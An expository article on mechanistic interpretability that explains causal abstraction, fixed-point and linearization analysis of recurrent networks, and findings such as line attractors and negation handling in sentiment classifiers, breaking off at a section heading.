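# Extracting the algorithms that neural networks learn, and editing or replacing them by design

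## What it means for a trained network to contain an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small operations. Each operation multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with each input. In gradient training, a program starts with random weights. It then measures the error of the network's outputs on a batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats these steps thousands or millions of times. The resulting weights let the network perform its task, but training doesn't produce a description of how the network does it.

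*Reverse engineering trained networks*, a research summary from a Technion laboratory, compares engineers who know the training rules to people who roughly know the laws of evolution but still don't understand a particular organism. Some trained networks nevertheless run procedures that a person can write down in a few lines. The effort to find such procedures is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens it to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The comparison is slightly optimistic because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code and may not have a short readable version.

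There are practical reasons to try anyway. An engineer who could locate the faulty step in a network might repair that step alone, whereas retraining costs money and can disturb behaviour that was already fine. An auditor approving a system for release needs to know what it will do on inputs that no test covered. Some auditors also look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs are weak evidence of whether one exists. Neuroscientists have used trained recurrent networks as models of the prefrontal cortex, as the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) recounts, and they can record and alter every unit in a network, which they cannot do in a brain.

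### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one element at a time. Between elements it carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, and at each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

A separate function turns the hidden state into an output. F has the same weights at every step, so the vector h must hold everything the network retains about earlier elements, however long the sequence is.

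Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, pass the whole sequence through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. Every position in the sequence has a vector, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the word or word fragment at that position and is added to by the layers. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give to every position, takes a weighted average of what it extracts there, and adds the result to the stream at the position it is working on. In a language model, a head can use only that position and earlier ones. The layer also contains a small feedforward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The residual stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything the layers have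 added so far, and Elhage and colleagues stress that it does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

### Variables, steps and a map

A network's weights determine everything it computes, but very different weights can carry out the same computation, so the algorithm has to be something those weights share. For example, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) note in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the computation unchanged. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) give a broader case in *Opening the AI black box*. Suppose the recurrent update has the form h(t+1) = Wh(t) + Vx(t) + b. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W, V and b with AWA⁻¹, AV and Ab gives a network whose hidden state is always A times the old one. If the output function undoes the A, the outputs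 are identical, so infinitely many sets of weights carry out the same computation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, spell out what that could be. An algorithm, for this purpose, is a set of intermediate variables together with the rules that compute each variable from others. A network implements the algorithm if there is a map from its activations to the values of those variables under which the two keep in step. They must keep in step even when an experimenter interferes. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for a change that the experimenter forces on the network, τ for the map from activations to variables, and ω for the map that turns a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. The condition is then

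τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task that takes four bits and outputs 1 if the first two bits and the last two bits both match, or if neither pair does. An obvious algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 when the first two bits are equal, and B₂, which is 1 when the last two are equal, then outputs 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal. They write out a small network for the task in which two hidden units respond to the first pair. One is active only if the first bit exceeds the second, and the other only if the second exceeds the first. The map for B₁ checks whether these two units have the same value. Forcing both units to zero should have the same effect on the output as setting B₁ to 1 in the algorithm, whatever the first two bits are.

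Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. When researchers looked for this algorithm in a network trained on the task by gradient descent, no grouping of individual neurons matched B₁ and B₂. They found the variables only after rotating a hidden layer's activation space. Each variable then corresponded to certain directions in that space, and many neurons contributed to each variable.

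A rotation is a simple map, but the claim that a network runs a given algorithm is empty until one says which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025: with no limit on the complexity of the map, and under mild assumptions about the network, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. Most work on language models allows only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition of implementation but also require an explanation to help predict what the network does on inputs nobody has tried, which is what matters to anyone who means to rely on the algorithm.

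### Two procedures for parity

Matching the network's outputs is a far weaker condition than any of this. Take the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. One procedure, the toggle, keeps a single bit that starts at 0, flips it whenever a 1 arrives and leaves it alone whenever a 0 arrives. Another procedure counts the 1s and checks at the end whether the total is odd. Here are both on the string 1101:

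| Read so far | 1 | 11 | 110 | 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A network could check whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s with a toggle, which switches between two states at each 1, or with a counter, which adds up the 1s and checks whether the total is even. Both give the same answer on every string, so testing outputs can't distinguish them. But the toggle is in the same state after 00 and 11, while the counter holds 0 after 00 and 2 after 11. A trained network that counts may well fail when the total exceeds the largest one in its training data, whereas a toggle wouldn't fail for this reason because it keeps no total.

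Both procedures exist in networks. Van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks on short strings and found that the error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 bits. For a network with 100 hidden units and training strings of up to ten bits, they treated each distinct hidden state as a state of an abstract machine and recorded which state followed which. The machine had many more than two states, but most were redundant. A standard reduction, which merges states that always lead to the same outputs, left exactly the toggle. However, a network that counted in fours, going 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, would reduce to the same two-state machine. The finite machine does rule out a count that grows without limit.

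In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it would compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. An attention head in the first layer gives every position equal weight, which yields the number of 1s divided by the length. The MLP uses this to mark the position whose index equals the number of 1s. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even. Their implementation made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence falls towards 50% as strings grow unless a step is added to rescale the activations. Chiang and Cholak could not get transformers to learn parity through training. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity,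 and Transformers*, have since proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. They also give a four-layer construction whose position codes, unlike Chiang and Cholak's, do not depend on the length of the string.

### Following the state or tracing the circuit

Researchers have two main ways to find out which procedure a network runs. One is to treat the network as a dynamical system, a rule for how a point moves through a space. The point is the hidden state, and the rule is F. Researchers study where the state goes under different inputs and where it comes to rest (at fixed points, which the next section covers). In a network that toggles, we would expect to see two groups of states, with every 1 sending the state from one group to the other. David Sussillo and Omri Barak started this line of work in 2013. It is appealing because, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports,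 many networks trained on the same task have widely different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points.

The alternative treats the network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. The aim is to find the circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The basic experiment is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component, or replaces its output with an uninformative value, and sees what stops working. Activation patching, a more precise experiment, copies an activation from one run into another. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) describe the usual form in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. The experimenter runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, then repeats the corrupted run with one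 piece of the clean run's activations pasted in. If the answer shifts back towards the clean one, the network was using that piece. Training a small classifier to read a quantity off the activations doesn't show this, since a network can contain information it doesn't use.

The dynamical approach suits recurrent networks because they apply one function, F, repeatedly. Understanding F is enough to understand the network on sequences of any length, and everything the network retains from past inputs is in a single vector that one can plot. But the units typically all feed one another, so there are no obvious parts to remove. A transformer has no single update rule to study, because each layer has different weights and runs once per pass. Its heads, however, work independently and add their outputs to a common stream, so one can remove a head and leave the others in place. Van Rossem and Saxe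 looked in a transformer for the merging of hidden states that produced the toggle in their recurrent networks. They found no clear sign of it in the hidden layer, only a similar pattern in the attention weights.

The architectures also tend to learn different algorithms. Li and colleagues trained transformers to track a set of objects through a series of shuffles. They found no evidence that the transformers simulated the shuffles step by step, which would need a layer for every shuffle. Instead, the transformers combined neighbouring shuffles into a single rearrangement, and each layer could double the number of shuffles that a rearrangement covered.

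Networks that perform the same task can rely on different numbers of components. He and colleagues used activation patching on 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, that had all learned running parity with 100% accuracy. They let a network read three bits, overwrote some of its hidden units with the values that a different three bits produce, and checked whether the final answer was correct for the substitute bits. For this to happen more than 90% of the time, ten networks needed two units overwritten, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Similarly, three language models from one family all recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer contained two heads in one model and three in each of the others.

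Those differences are in where a variable sits, and the algorithm might still be the same. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the training set-up led networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Several explanations can also fit a single network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed, and finds several circuits that reproduce the behaviour and several algorithms that align with the activations.

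### Describing, transcribing, editing, replacing

Someone who has found an algorithm in a network can describe, transcribe, edit or replace it. Describing it means stating what the variables are, how they change and where in the activations they sit. For example, the toggle network holds one bit along a particular direction, and a 1 flips it. Transcribing the algorithm means writing it as code that runs without the network. The toggle becomes a one-line loop, and Michaud and colleagues have a program that automatically turns some small recurrent networks into Python. Editing means calculating a change and writing it into the existing weights, for instance so that the bit flips on 0s and the network reports the parity of the zeros. Replacing means removing the network, or a component of it, and putting in something designed from a specification. The replacement can be ordinary code or untrained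 weights, such as Chiang and Cholak's counter or the output of *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns programs into transformers.

Transcribing, editing and replacing a network's algorithm require different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a network works by toggling, and an engineer transcribes it as a program that counts but always gives the same outputs. That may be enough for someone who only wants working code. It won't help the engineer edit the network, because the weights contain no counter to change. Replacing the whole network requires only a correct specification of what it should do, with no knowledge of its insides. Replacing one component is harder, since the new part has to accept and produce activations in the form that the rest of the network uses.

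## Finding fixed points and linearizing around them

A recurrent network with a hundred units has a hidden state with a hundred coordinates, and plots of them over time are hard to interpret. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) proposed studying the network's fixed points and slow points. A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the update F leaves unchanged while the input x stays constant, so that h* = F(h*, x). A slow point is a state that the update changes very little. They hypothesized that these points, and the network's behavior near them, can reveal how it computes.

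A network that holds a value between inputs usually needs a state that stays the same, at least for as long as the task lasts. Close to such a fixed point, even a very nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one, and mathematicians know how to solve linear systems.

If we hold the input constant and let the network run, it will often settle at a stable fixed point, one that nearby states move towards. Running the dynamics backwards finds the fixed points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Saddles matter because they often sit between two memories, and a state that comes near a saddle then moves towards one memory or the other.

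### Minimizing the speed

Sussillo and Barak's solution was to turn the search into a minimization problem. For a network that updates in steps, define

q(h) = ½|F(h, x) − h|²

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so q is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero at every fixed point, saddles included, and positive everywhere else. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time. There q is half the squared velocity, and a direction that holds its value has eigenvalue 0 where a stepwise network has eigenvalue 1. The rest of the analysis carries over.)

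The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Fix the input. If the task delivers brief pulses, set the input to zero, because the interesting question is what the network does between pulses. If the input stays on throughout a trial, use its actual value.
2. Run the trained network on the task and collect hidden states that it passes through. These are the starting points, and they keep the search near the region that the network uses.
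3. From each starting point, adjust h to lower q, leaving the weights alone. Different starts lead to different minima, so the search needs many of them.
4. Merge duplicates and sort what remains by its value of q. A point where q is zero to within numerical precision counts as a fixed point. A local minimum with a larger q is a slow point that Sussillo and Barak call a ghost. To collect slow points more generally, stop each search once q falls below a chosen cut-off.
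5. At each point, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F with respect to h, and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Analysts choose the cut-off themselves, and their choices vary widely. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts six searches for each of two rhythms and accepts a fixed point when the squared speed is below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026) uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. A looser cut-off will find more slow points, so a count of them means little without the cut-off used.

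### What an eigenvalue says about memory

Suppose the state is a small distance δ(t) from a fixed point. One step later, to a good approximation,

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

where J is the Jacobian at that point. An eigenvector v is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, so that Jv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. After n steps, a displacement along v has grown or shrunk by a factor of λⁿ. If |λ| is below 1 the network forgets the displacement, and if it is above 1 the displacement grows. A complex pair of eigenvalues makes the state spiral, and the angle of λ gives the rotation per step.

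Setting |λ|ⁿ equal to e^(−n/τ) gives the memory span as a time constant, τ = −1/ln|λ|, the number of steps a displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

| λ | Fraction left after 10 steps | Time constant in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising an eigenvalue's magnitude |λ| from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the memory tenfold. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) uses the largest |λ| at slow points to measure how well its networks hold information during the memory periods of a task.

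Eigenvalues give the duration of a memory, and eigenvectors help to show what goes into it. If a small input u arrives, the displacement becomes Jδ + Bu, where B contains the derivatives of F with respect to the input. For each eigenvalue there is also a left eigenvector l, a row vector with lJ = λl. Multiplying through by l gives

l·δ(t+1) ≈ λ l·δ(t) + l·Bu

The amount stored in that direction is l·δ, and the input adds l·Bu to it. An input for which l·Bu is zero does not change the stored amount.

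### A network with one unit

The smallest example is a single unit with the update h → tanh(wh). The state h = 0 is always a fixed point, and the Jacobian there is w.

With w = 0.9, zero is the only fixed point, and the unit loses its initial value as its state decays to zero. Starting from 0.5, the state falls to 0.137 after ten steps. The linear approximation gives 0.174, which is too high because it ignores how tanh flattens away from zero. The two agree better closer to zero, where the time constant is the 9.5 steps in the table.

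With w = 1.1, zero becomes unstable, and two stable fixed points appear near 0.503 and −0.503. The eigenvalue at each is w(1 − h²), or about 0.82, so small disturbances decay with a time constant of about five steps. Changing a single weight has turned a leaky unit into a memory that can store one bit in the sign of h. The section on editing covers this kind of change.

A brief input can flip the bit. With the update tanh(1.1h + u) and a starting state of −0.503, a one-step pulse of u = 0.5 moves the state to −0.053, which is still negative, so it returns to −0.503. A pulse of 0.6 moves it to 0.047, and it then climbs to 0.503 over a few dozen steps. The unstable fixed point at zero is the boundary, so the side of zero the state is on after the pulse determines where it settles.

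### The 3-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network that had to store three bits at once, with one input and one output for each bit. Each input was zero most of the time but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output had to take that value and hold it until the next pulse on the same input, regardless of pulses on the other two. The network had 1,000 randomly connected units. Training changed only the output weights, but this also altered the network's dynamics because the outputs fed back into it.

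They ran the network through every transition between memory states, picked 600 of the states it visited, and minimized q starting from each, with the input at zero. The searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Two had four unstable directions each, and the other sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction.

States started just to either side of a saddle, along its unstable direction, ended at different memories. To check that the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and varied the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the state came closer to the saddle before falling back. Past a certain strength, it moved to the new memory instead. A normal pulse therefore works much as it does in the one-unit network. It pushes the state across a boundary,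 and the network's own dynamics carry the state to the new memory after the pulse ends. This is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because they varied the pulse and the state responded as the map implied.

The trained network stores three bits and flips them one at a time, but its internal layout is messier than that of a network an engineer would build for the job. Three independent copies of the one-unit memory, each with w = 1.1, would have 27 fixed points, of which eight are stable, twelve have one unstable direction, six have two and one has three. The trained network has the same number of stable points but sixteen saddles with one unstable direction, and Sussillo and Barak note that some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. It also has two points with four unstable directions, for which they found no obvious use.

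### Slow points

A trained network doesn't need to hold a value forever, and a point where the state merely crawls may be good enough. Sussillo and Barak show how such a point arises in a system with two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is negative there are two fixed points. They merge as a rises to zero, and when a is slightly positive there are none, but q still has a local minimum between their former positions. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the paper prints −√2 for the second, but its matrix gives −2). States approach quickly along one direction and then drift slowly along the other, so trajectories still converge onto a single path after the fixed points have vanished.

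Their 100-unit network for averaging is a more practical case. It received pulses with values between −1 and 1, and after each pulse it had to output the average of the last two. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, whereas the obvious design would have a plane of fixed points, with one dimension for each stored value. At each slow point, small displacements barely decayed along two directions and decayed fast along all the others. States on the sheet drifted so slowly that Sussillo and Barak had to simulate 1,000 seconds to show it clearly, while a trial took about 30 seconds. A line of slow points can store one continuous quantity in the same way, as it does in the sentiment classifiers of the next section.

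### When the linear picture is justified

The approximation δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t) omits the curvature of F and the leftover motion at the point, which is zero only at a true fixed point. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both. At a fixed point, small enough displacements generally satisfy this. At a slow point, the displacement must be large enough for the linear term to exceed the leftover motion but small enough for the curvature not to matter, so the approximation holds only in a ring-shaped zone around the point.

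The Hartman-Grobman theorem justifies linearizing around a hyperbolic fixed point, because it shows that the nearby dynamics are qualitatively the same as those of the linearization (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021, *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*). For a network that updates in discrete steps, hyperbolic means that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. This condition is awkward here because a perfect memory for a continuous quantity requires an eigenvalue of 1.

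The linear approximation fails for the one-unit network when w = 1. The eigenvalue at zero is then 1, so the approximation predicts that any small displacement will last forever. But tanh(h) is slightly closer to zero than h, so the state shrinks very slowly, and a displacement of 0.1 takes about 450 steps to halve. Smith and colleagues say that the gap in the theorem has not caused major trouble in practice. That seems plausible for tasks that last a few dozen steps, but we can't infer from it what a network will still remember after thousands. The theorem also doesn't specify how far from the fixed point the resemblance extends.

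### Inputs, transients and cycles

Fixed points depend on the input, and changing the input can move or remove them, so an analysis at zero input alone would miss these changes. In the one-unit memory with w = 1.1, a constant input of 0.021 removes the negative stable state and so eventually erases a stored −1. A one-step pulse of 0.5, more than twenty times as strong, leaves the bit unchanged.

Sussillo and Barak handled constant inputs by searching for fixed points separately under each one. They trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input that specified the frequency. For every input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation with two unstable directions that formed a spiral. The spiral's rate of rotation closely matched the target frequency. The network's state never comes near these points while it oscillates, so the linear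 approximation might not have held along the oscillation. They checked it by confirming that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories.

Fixed-point analysis is harder when the input changes at every step. A network reading a sentence, for example, receives a new word before its state has had time to settle. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) studies networks that sort sentences by what the speaker wants. It finds both stable points and saddles in these networks, and it analyzes the effect of the changing inputs in a separate stage, after the fixed points and the linearized dynamics.

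A network may also finish its computation while its state is still moving quickly, without passing near a slow point. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) observes that researchers have used the method mostly on cognitive tasks because it depends on fixed points. The method suits remembering and deciding because they involve waiting, which movement often doesn't.

Some systems have no fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, build one whose state circles at a constant rate and settles at a radius of either 1 or 3. The boundary between these two stable behaviours is at radius 2, but minimizing q would never lead to a fixed point because the state never stops moving.

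Even where fixed points exist, they don't show the whole boundary between two memories' basins of attraction, the sets of states that settle into each memory. A saddle is a single point on that boundary, which may have dozens of dimensions. Dabholkar and Barak train a second network to compute a function ψ that is zero on the boundary and grows exponentially as the state moves from there towards a memory. In a 64-unit network that stored one bit, they drew many curved paths from one stable state to the other and used simulations to find where each path crossed the boundary. The zeros of ψ fell close to those crossings. They could then compute a push that flips the bit and is smaller than one aimed straight at the other memory. Some valid solutions for ψ are zero across a whole basin or miss part of the boundary, so training has to avoid them.

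### Switching between linearizations

A network with many fixed points has many linear approximations, and the standard method doesn't specify which one to use for a given state. The usual choice is the one around the nearest point. Sussillo and Barak tried this on their averaging network, replacing it with linear systems around 2,000 slow points. The replacement stored a new pulse fairly well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067. It was much worse at moving the previous pulse into the older slot, where the mean squared error was 0.074, or a typical error of about 0.27 on values between −1 and 1.

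Errors also build up, because each approximate step starts from the result of the last one. Linearized trajectories drifted so far from the real ones that Smith and colleagues could evaluate the standard method only one step at a time, starting each prediction from the network's true state.

Their alternative, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, makes the linear approximation part of training. Alongside the recurrent network F they train a small expansion network E. At each step E takes the current state a(t−1) of the linear system and picks a point e(t) to expand around. The linear system then moves according to

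a(t) − e(t) = J(e(t)) (a(t−1) − e(t)) + B(e(t)) (u(t) − u*)

where u* is a reference input, usually zero. J and B come from the weights of F, so the linear system has no separate dynamics to learn. The training objective rewards both systems for solving the task, and adds penalties for expansion points that are not nearly fixed and for differences between the two systems' states.

On a version of the 3-bit task with a 100-unit network, the linear system could run whole trials on its own, with much less error than the standard method made over single steps. It also showed how the network ignores irrelevant pulses. At each of eight expansion points, Smith and colleagues multiplied the leading left eigenvectors by the effect of every possible input. The products were essentially zero except for the pulses that would flip a bit.

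However, training the two together changed how the network stored the eight memories. An ordinary network of the same type had stable points at the memories with saddles between them. The jointly trained one used eight marginally stable points, with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Joint training produced the same change when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. On a different task, in which the network added up one of two noisy signals, the solution hardly changed. Joint training is therefore a good way to get a network that one can analyse, but an auditor who retrains a finished network this way can't assume that the new version works like the original.

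### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

Minimizing q cannot prove that we have found every fixed point, since another starting point might lead to a new one. We can find them all if the network's units use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Once we specify which units are on and which are off, the update is exactly linear apart from a constant. We can then solve one set of linear equations for the fixed point and check that the solution switches on the units we assumed. Checking every on-off pattern becomes impractical as the network grows, because N units have 2^N patterns.

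Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, show that most of these patterns are irrelevant if the matrix of recurrent weights has low rank. With rank R, any part of the state outside a certain R-dimensional space dies away, so all the fixed points lie inside it. Each unit cuts that space in two along a flat boundary. By a theorem of Zaslavsky's, N such cuts divide it into at most

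C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,R)

regions, where C(N,r) is the number of ways to choose r units from N. For a fixed rank, the number of linear systems to solve grows like N^R instead of 2^N. With 100 units and rank 2, that means at most 5,051 small systems instead of about 10³⁰. At rank 5 it is already 79 million, and Pals and colleagues acknowledge that the cost may be too high even at moderate rank.

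The method found all 17 fixed points of a rank-2 network that remembers an angle. SCYFI, an earlier approximate search, generally missed some of them when given the same number of matrix inversions. But SCYFI can be faster for some networks, and restricting it to the regions that the network's state can reach greatly shrinks its search.

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) builds on these exact solutions. Its algorithm starts from a saddle and traces the surface of states that flow into it, which forms the boundary between territories. Within the saddle's region, the eigenvectors with |λ| below 1 give this surface directly. To extend it, the algorithm runs sample points backwards into neighbouring regions and fits a new piece of surface in each, which requires an invertible update. Running the procedure forwards traces the surface of states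 that flow out of the saddle. If the two surfaces cross away from the saddle, the network has chaotic dynamics, so the method can detect chaos that a list of fixed points would not reveal.

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use fixed points to simplify a network. They train a network whose units are all linear except for ten ReLUs, then solve for the fixed point in each region the state visits. Next they look for ReLUs they can make linear without merging two regions with different fixed points, and retrain the reduced network with the original as its teacher. On the 3-bit flip-flop, this produced a minimal network with six ReLUs in 78% of cases on average, while training a six-ReLU network from scratch succeeded in 29%.

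Tamura and Tanaka's results also suggest that the task determines only part of a network's layout. They compared the fixed points with the grid of 27 that three independent bits would have. The successful small networks all had the eight memories in the right places, but only about 41% of the expected saddles appeared in the reduced networks, and 24% in those trained from scratch. So on the flip-flop, the shared arrangement of fixed points that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports holds for the memories but much less for the saddles between them. Predicting which disturbances will flip a bit therefore requires mapping the particular network.

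## Algorithms found in trained recurrent networks

Sussillo and Barak tried fixed-point analysis on small artificial tasks, such as storing three bits. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied it to sentiment classification, a standard language task. The network reads a review one word at a time and decides whether the review is positive or negative.

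### A running score

The researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. The LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old hidden state to keep at each step. The fourth kind, the "vanilla" network, has no gates.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Plots of its individual units over the course of a review are unreadable, but two or three directions account for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state as a whole. A search with the input set to zero found about 500 fixed points, which lay along a single curve. This curve is a line attractor, meaning that nearby states move towards it and states on it stay where they are. The output weights read out the position along the line, with positive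 reviews at one end and negative ones at the other.

The network therefore keeps a running score. A word like "delicious" moves the state towards the positive end, "horrible" moves it towards the negative end, and most words hardly move it. Written as a procedure, this is

s(t) = s(t−1) + v(word t)

with the sign of s at the end of the review as the answer. It is a special case of an equation from the previous section, in which the amount stored along a direction is multiplied by λ at every step and gains l·Bu from the input. Here λ is close to 1, and l·Bu is the word's value v.

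Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested several predictions of this explanation. Without input, the state should settle on the line and stop. When they started the network from random states of the kind it visits, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. The network should also retain information for a very long time along one direction. The slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a word at the start would still have about 84% of its effect in the slowest direction at the end, but only 17% in the other two.

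As expected, the value l·Bu was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones at fixed points all along the line. The direction in which the network stores this value also pointed along the line, as it should. These results are consistent with one another, but they are mostly measurements of geometry. A more direct test would be to overwrite the score halfway through a review and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

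The linear approximation had an error of about 10% over a single step, but the errors accumulated over a whole review, so the linearized LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task did nearly as well as the LSTM, coming within about 3% of it.

The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, except that the vanilla network on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. Agreement between such different networks is less surprising given how well plain word counting does. A bag-of-words model gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. In this study it scored 88.5% on IMDB, slightly above all four recurrent networks. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network, so a running score can explain most of that network's accuracy, but something else has to explain the remaining 2.4 points.

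### Negation and emphasis

A running score that adds up the sentiment of each word ignores word order, so it can't treat "not bad" as praise. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, showed that word order accounts for a trained GRU's advantage over a bag-of-words model. When they shuffled the words of each Yelp review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to near the bag-of-words level.

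To see what a solution might look like, they first made up a tiny language. It had five ordinary words worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, an intensifier that doubled the value of the next word, and a negator that reversed the sign of the next four. Networks trained to keep a running total again developed a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, but the intensifier and the negator pushed it off the line, where the same word had a different effect. For example, "good" normally raised the score by 1 but lowered it by 1 after "not". The state stayed off the line for exactly as long as each modifier was supposed to last, which was one step for an intensifier and four for a negator.

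The matrix B from the previous section, which describes how an input changes the state, depends on the current state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used this to find modifiers in real English without deciding in advance which words they were. They started the Yelp-trained GRU from a point on the line, fed it each of the 10,000 most common words in turn, and measured how much B changed. Most words changed it very little, but words like "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot, as did less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

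Negators and intensifiers pushed the network's state into what was nearly a plane, with two directions accounting for 96.2% of the variation among the pushes. Negators pushed it to one side of the plane and intensifiers to the other. The effect faded with an average time constant of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The faster direction also handled phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars", where only the next word matters.

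The two directions along which the hidden state varied most did not contain this plane, so an analyst who looked only at those directions would have found the running score and missed the negation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the negation by looking for changes in how the network responded to its next input.

They also removed the hidden state's component in the modifier plane at every step of a review. The network still added up positive and negative words but no longer adjusted them for context. This result is better evidence than the geometry of the line attractor because the intervention disabled one part of the procedure while the other kept working.

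The same method revealed two smaller effects. The network's initial state lies far from the line, at a position that acts like an intensifier, so the first words of a review count for more. Removing the initial state's component in the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane did not lower it. The last words also count for more, because each word has an extra effect on the output that takes about 50 steps to fade. Adding 50 blank words to the end of every review gives this effect time to fade, and the network then classified 20 fewer test reviews correctly. Both effects are tiny, but one would need details like these to predict how the network handles a borderline case.

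Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added these discoveries to the bag-of-words model. Each word kept its fixed weight β, but it also got extra weights that applied only in the wake of a modifier:

score = b + Σ over words t of [β(t) + Σ over p of m(t) βₚ(t)]

Here b is a constant, and m(t) jumps when a modifier occurs and then decays exponentially. They allowed 400 modifiers and three sets of extra weights, and treated the beginning and end of the review as modifiers too.

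| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Bag of words with modifiers, beginning and end | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Vanilla network | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the extended model closes about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. On IMDB, it beats three of the four networks but closes only about 60% of the gap to the LSTM. The result shows that a score with fading modifiers can do the task about as well as the GRU. It's weaker evidence about how the GRU works, because Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the model's weights to the reviews instead of extracting them from the network.

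### Several classes

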